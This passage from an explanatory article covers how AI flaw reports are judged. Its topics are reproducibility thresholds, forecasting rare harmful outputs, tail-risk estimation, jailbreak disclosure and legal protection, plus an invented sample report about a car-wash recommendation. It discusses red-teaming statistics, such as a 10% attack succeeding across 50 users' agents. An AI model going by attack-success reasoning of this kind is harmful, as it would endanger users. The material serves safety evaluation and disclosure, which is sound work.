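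Researchers can also repeat the test and submit only their best result. If the true rate is 40%, there is a 75% chance that at least one of three separate batches of ten runs passes. The developer can prevent this by doing the final runs itself or by requiring a complete log, as the DEF CON organizers did.

### Rare but severe failures

More runs make the 50% rule more accurate, but the rule still excludes rare and severe failures. An attack that works 10% of the time falls far below the threshold, but an attacker who tries it on 50 people's agents has an over 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Even without an attacker, a failure that is very rare per response can happen every day on a popular chatbot.

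Developers can't find such failures by waiting for them to appear in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting them by estimating, for each prompt in a test set, the probability that a single response will show the behaviour. Even if no response fails during the test, some prompts are more likely to produce a failure than others, and the highest probabilities rise predictably as the set of prompts grows.

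Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) often follows a power law, which means that it shrinks by about the same factor whenever n becomes ten times larger. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives

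- 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest prompt in 10,000
- 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for the riskiest prompt in 100,000.

The developer would therefore learn from a test with only 1,000 prompts that some users will probably find a prompt that fails in more than 1% of runs.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test, but attackers change their prompts when one doesn't work. It is also sensitive to chance, because each forecast depends on only the ten riskiest prompts.

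### Later work on rare failures

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much a single run can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open-weight models. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One run at temperature zero | 10,000 runs at temperature 1 |
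|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The higher temperature probably accounts for some of the increase. Scoring errors could also have raised it, because a language model judged whether each response was harmful. If it wrongly marked one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 runs. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a single good response is clearly weak evidence that a request is safe.

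Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate rare failure rates with a tenth to a twentieth of the runs. They sample responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which failures are common, then weight each response by

probability in the real model / probability in the unsafe version

Suppose a harmful response appears in 20% of the unsafe version's runs but has a probability of 0.002% in the real model. Each appearance then counts as 0.0001 of a failure, so the average over many runs is 0.002%, the correct rate.

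This method suits user reports because it starts from one fixed prompt. A developer who receives a single alarming response could use it to estimate how often the prompt produces such a response, without asking the user to run it thousands of times. Outsiders could do the same only for open-weight models. The estimate would apply only to that exact prompt, since Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording can change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

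OpenAI tested a broader approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), having unreleased models respond in realistic conversations and counting the failures. The counts gave useful estimates of failure rates after release, including when the conversations came from public chat collections that outside researchers can also use.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this approach can miss very rare failures, because they may never appear in the simulation. The researchers instead estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They keep the 10% of prompts with the worst responses, generate similar prompts, keep the worst 10% of those, and so on. If 40% of the prompts produce responses past the danger threshold after three such stages, the estimated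 probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%.

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 responses from a model and no access to its weights, so the method also works on closed models such as GPT-5.4. So far they have applied it only to overlong and repetitive responses. Their prompts are strings of tokens generated by a formula, so the results can be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often real users see the problem.

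### Why developers still need to sort reports

Even with these methods, developers have to choose which reports to investigate. McGregor and colleagues compared each of the 200 decisions at DEF CON to a small peer review, and commercial bounty platforms receive far more reports. The platform HackenProof says it received an average of about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the figure for the previous December (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). Most of these reports concern software security, and the increase comes partly from people using AI to find bugs and write them up. HackerOne, another platform, now checks researchers' identities and uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates.

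A reproducibility threshold is an easy way to sort reports, because staff can apply it without first agreeing on how harmful a behaviour is. It works best for minor faults and for attacks that their writers can refine until they work reliably. Severe failures that appear by chance are much less suited to it, because the user who saw one can't make it happen more often.

For severe failures, a developer could ask for a well-measured rate instead of a high one. Three failures in 3,000 logged runs give a 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.29%, which is good evidence of a real problem even though the rate is far below a 50% threshold. OpenAI leaves some room for such reports. It considers flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they lead directly to user harm and there are specific steps to fix them.

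### A common form and legal protection

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and legal protection for people who look for them in good faith. They also wanted developers to report what they do about the flaws. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Longpre compared AI companies unfavourably with the software industry, which has long had procedures for dealing with flaw reports.

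*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting form. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which had between seven and 53 fields. Only three let people stay anonymous. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box, so even a careful user might omit details an engineer needs to find the right system.

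The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise it produces a file that the user can download or send to several developers and incident databases at once. Sending it to several developers helps when one flaw affects several companies' models, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

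A demo of FLARE-AI was online by mid-2026. The team had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and several public bodies, and some of these partners had committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Legal protection has advanced less. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. HackerOne (2026) published a standard commitment in January. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictions in its terms of service and support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The commitment covers only systems the company owns or controls.

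HackerOne's framework for good-faith AI research is voluntary, and the announcement named no company that had signed up. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A study of bias or flattery, for example, may not count as security research. Barton-Cooper writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that researchers who look for harmful answers may break a developer's usage rules, and that protections for researchers often exclude jailbreaks. People who repeat a harmless question to check a screenshot face much less risk.

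### A model report

The following report and the product it describes are invented, but the report contains the information a developer or another user would need to repeat the test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | ExampleChat sometimes recommends walking to a car wash to someone who wants to wash their car |
| Platform | ExampleChat website, free plan, used in Germany |
| Date and time | October 2, 2026, 14:05 to 17:40 UTC |
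| Model label | "Example 4 Fast", shown under every response; no snapshot shown |
| Settings | Thinking level "Standard"; memory, custom instructions and web search off; temperature not shown |
| Full conversation | One message with nothing before it: "My car is dirty and I want to wash it. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" First failing response: "Walk. It's less than a minute away, and you'll save fuel." Shared links to all 120 chats attached |
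| Definition of failure | The final recommendation is to walk; chosen before the first run |
| Number of runs | 40, fixed in advance, each in a new chat |
| Number of failures | 14 (35%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 50%) |
| Control results | Same message with "The car is at home and has to be at the car wash" added: 1 failure in 40 runs, alternating with the main runs |
| Other wording | "Should I drive or walk?" at the end: 12 failures in 40 runs |
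| Left out of the count | The response that prompted the test, on September 30 |
| Already public? | Yes, posted on Reddit on September 30 |

In the control comparison, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 14 failures against one only about three times in 10,000, so the model probably fails because it doesn't work out for itself that the car has to be there. The order of "walk" and "drive" is unlikely to be responsible, because the other wording gave a similar result.

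OpenAI's bounty would not pay for this report, and the judges at DEF CON would have asked which claim in the documentation it contradicted. But an engineer could easily confirm it, since a failure rate of 35% gives a 99% chance of at least one failure in ten runs.
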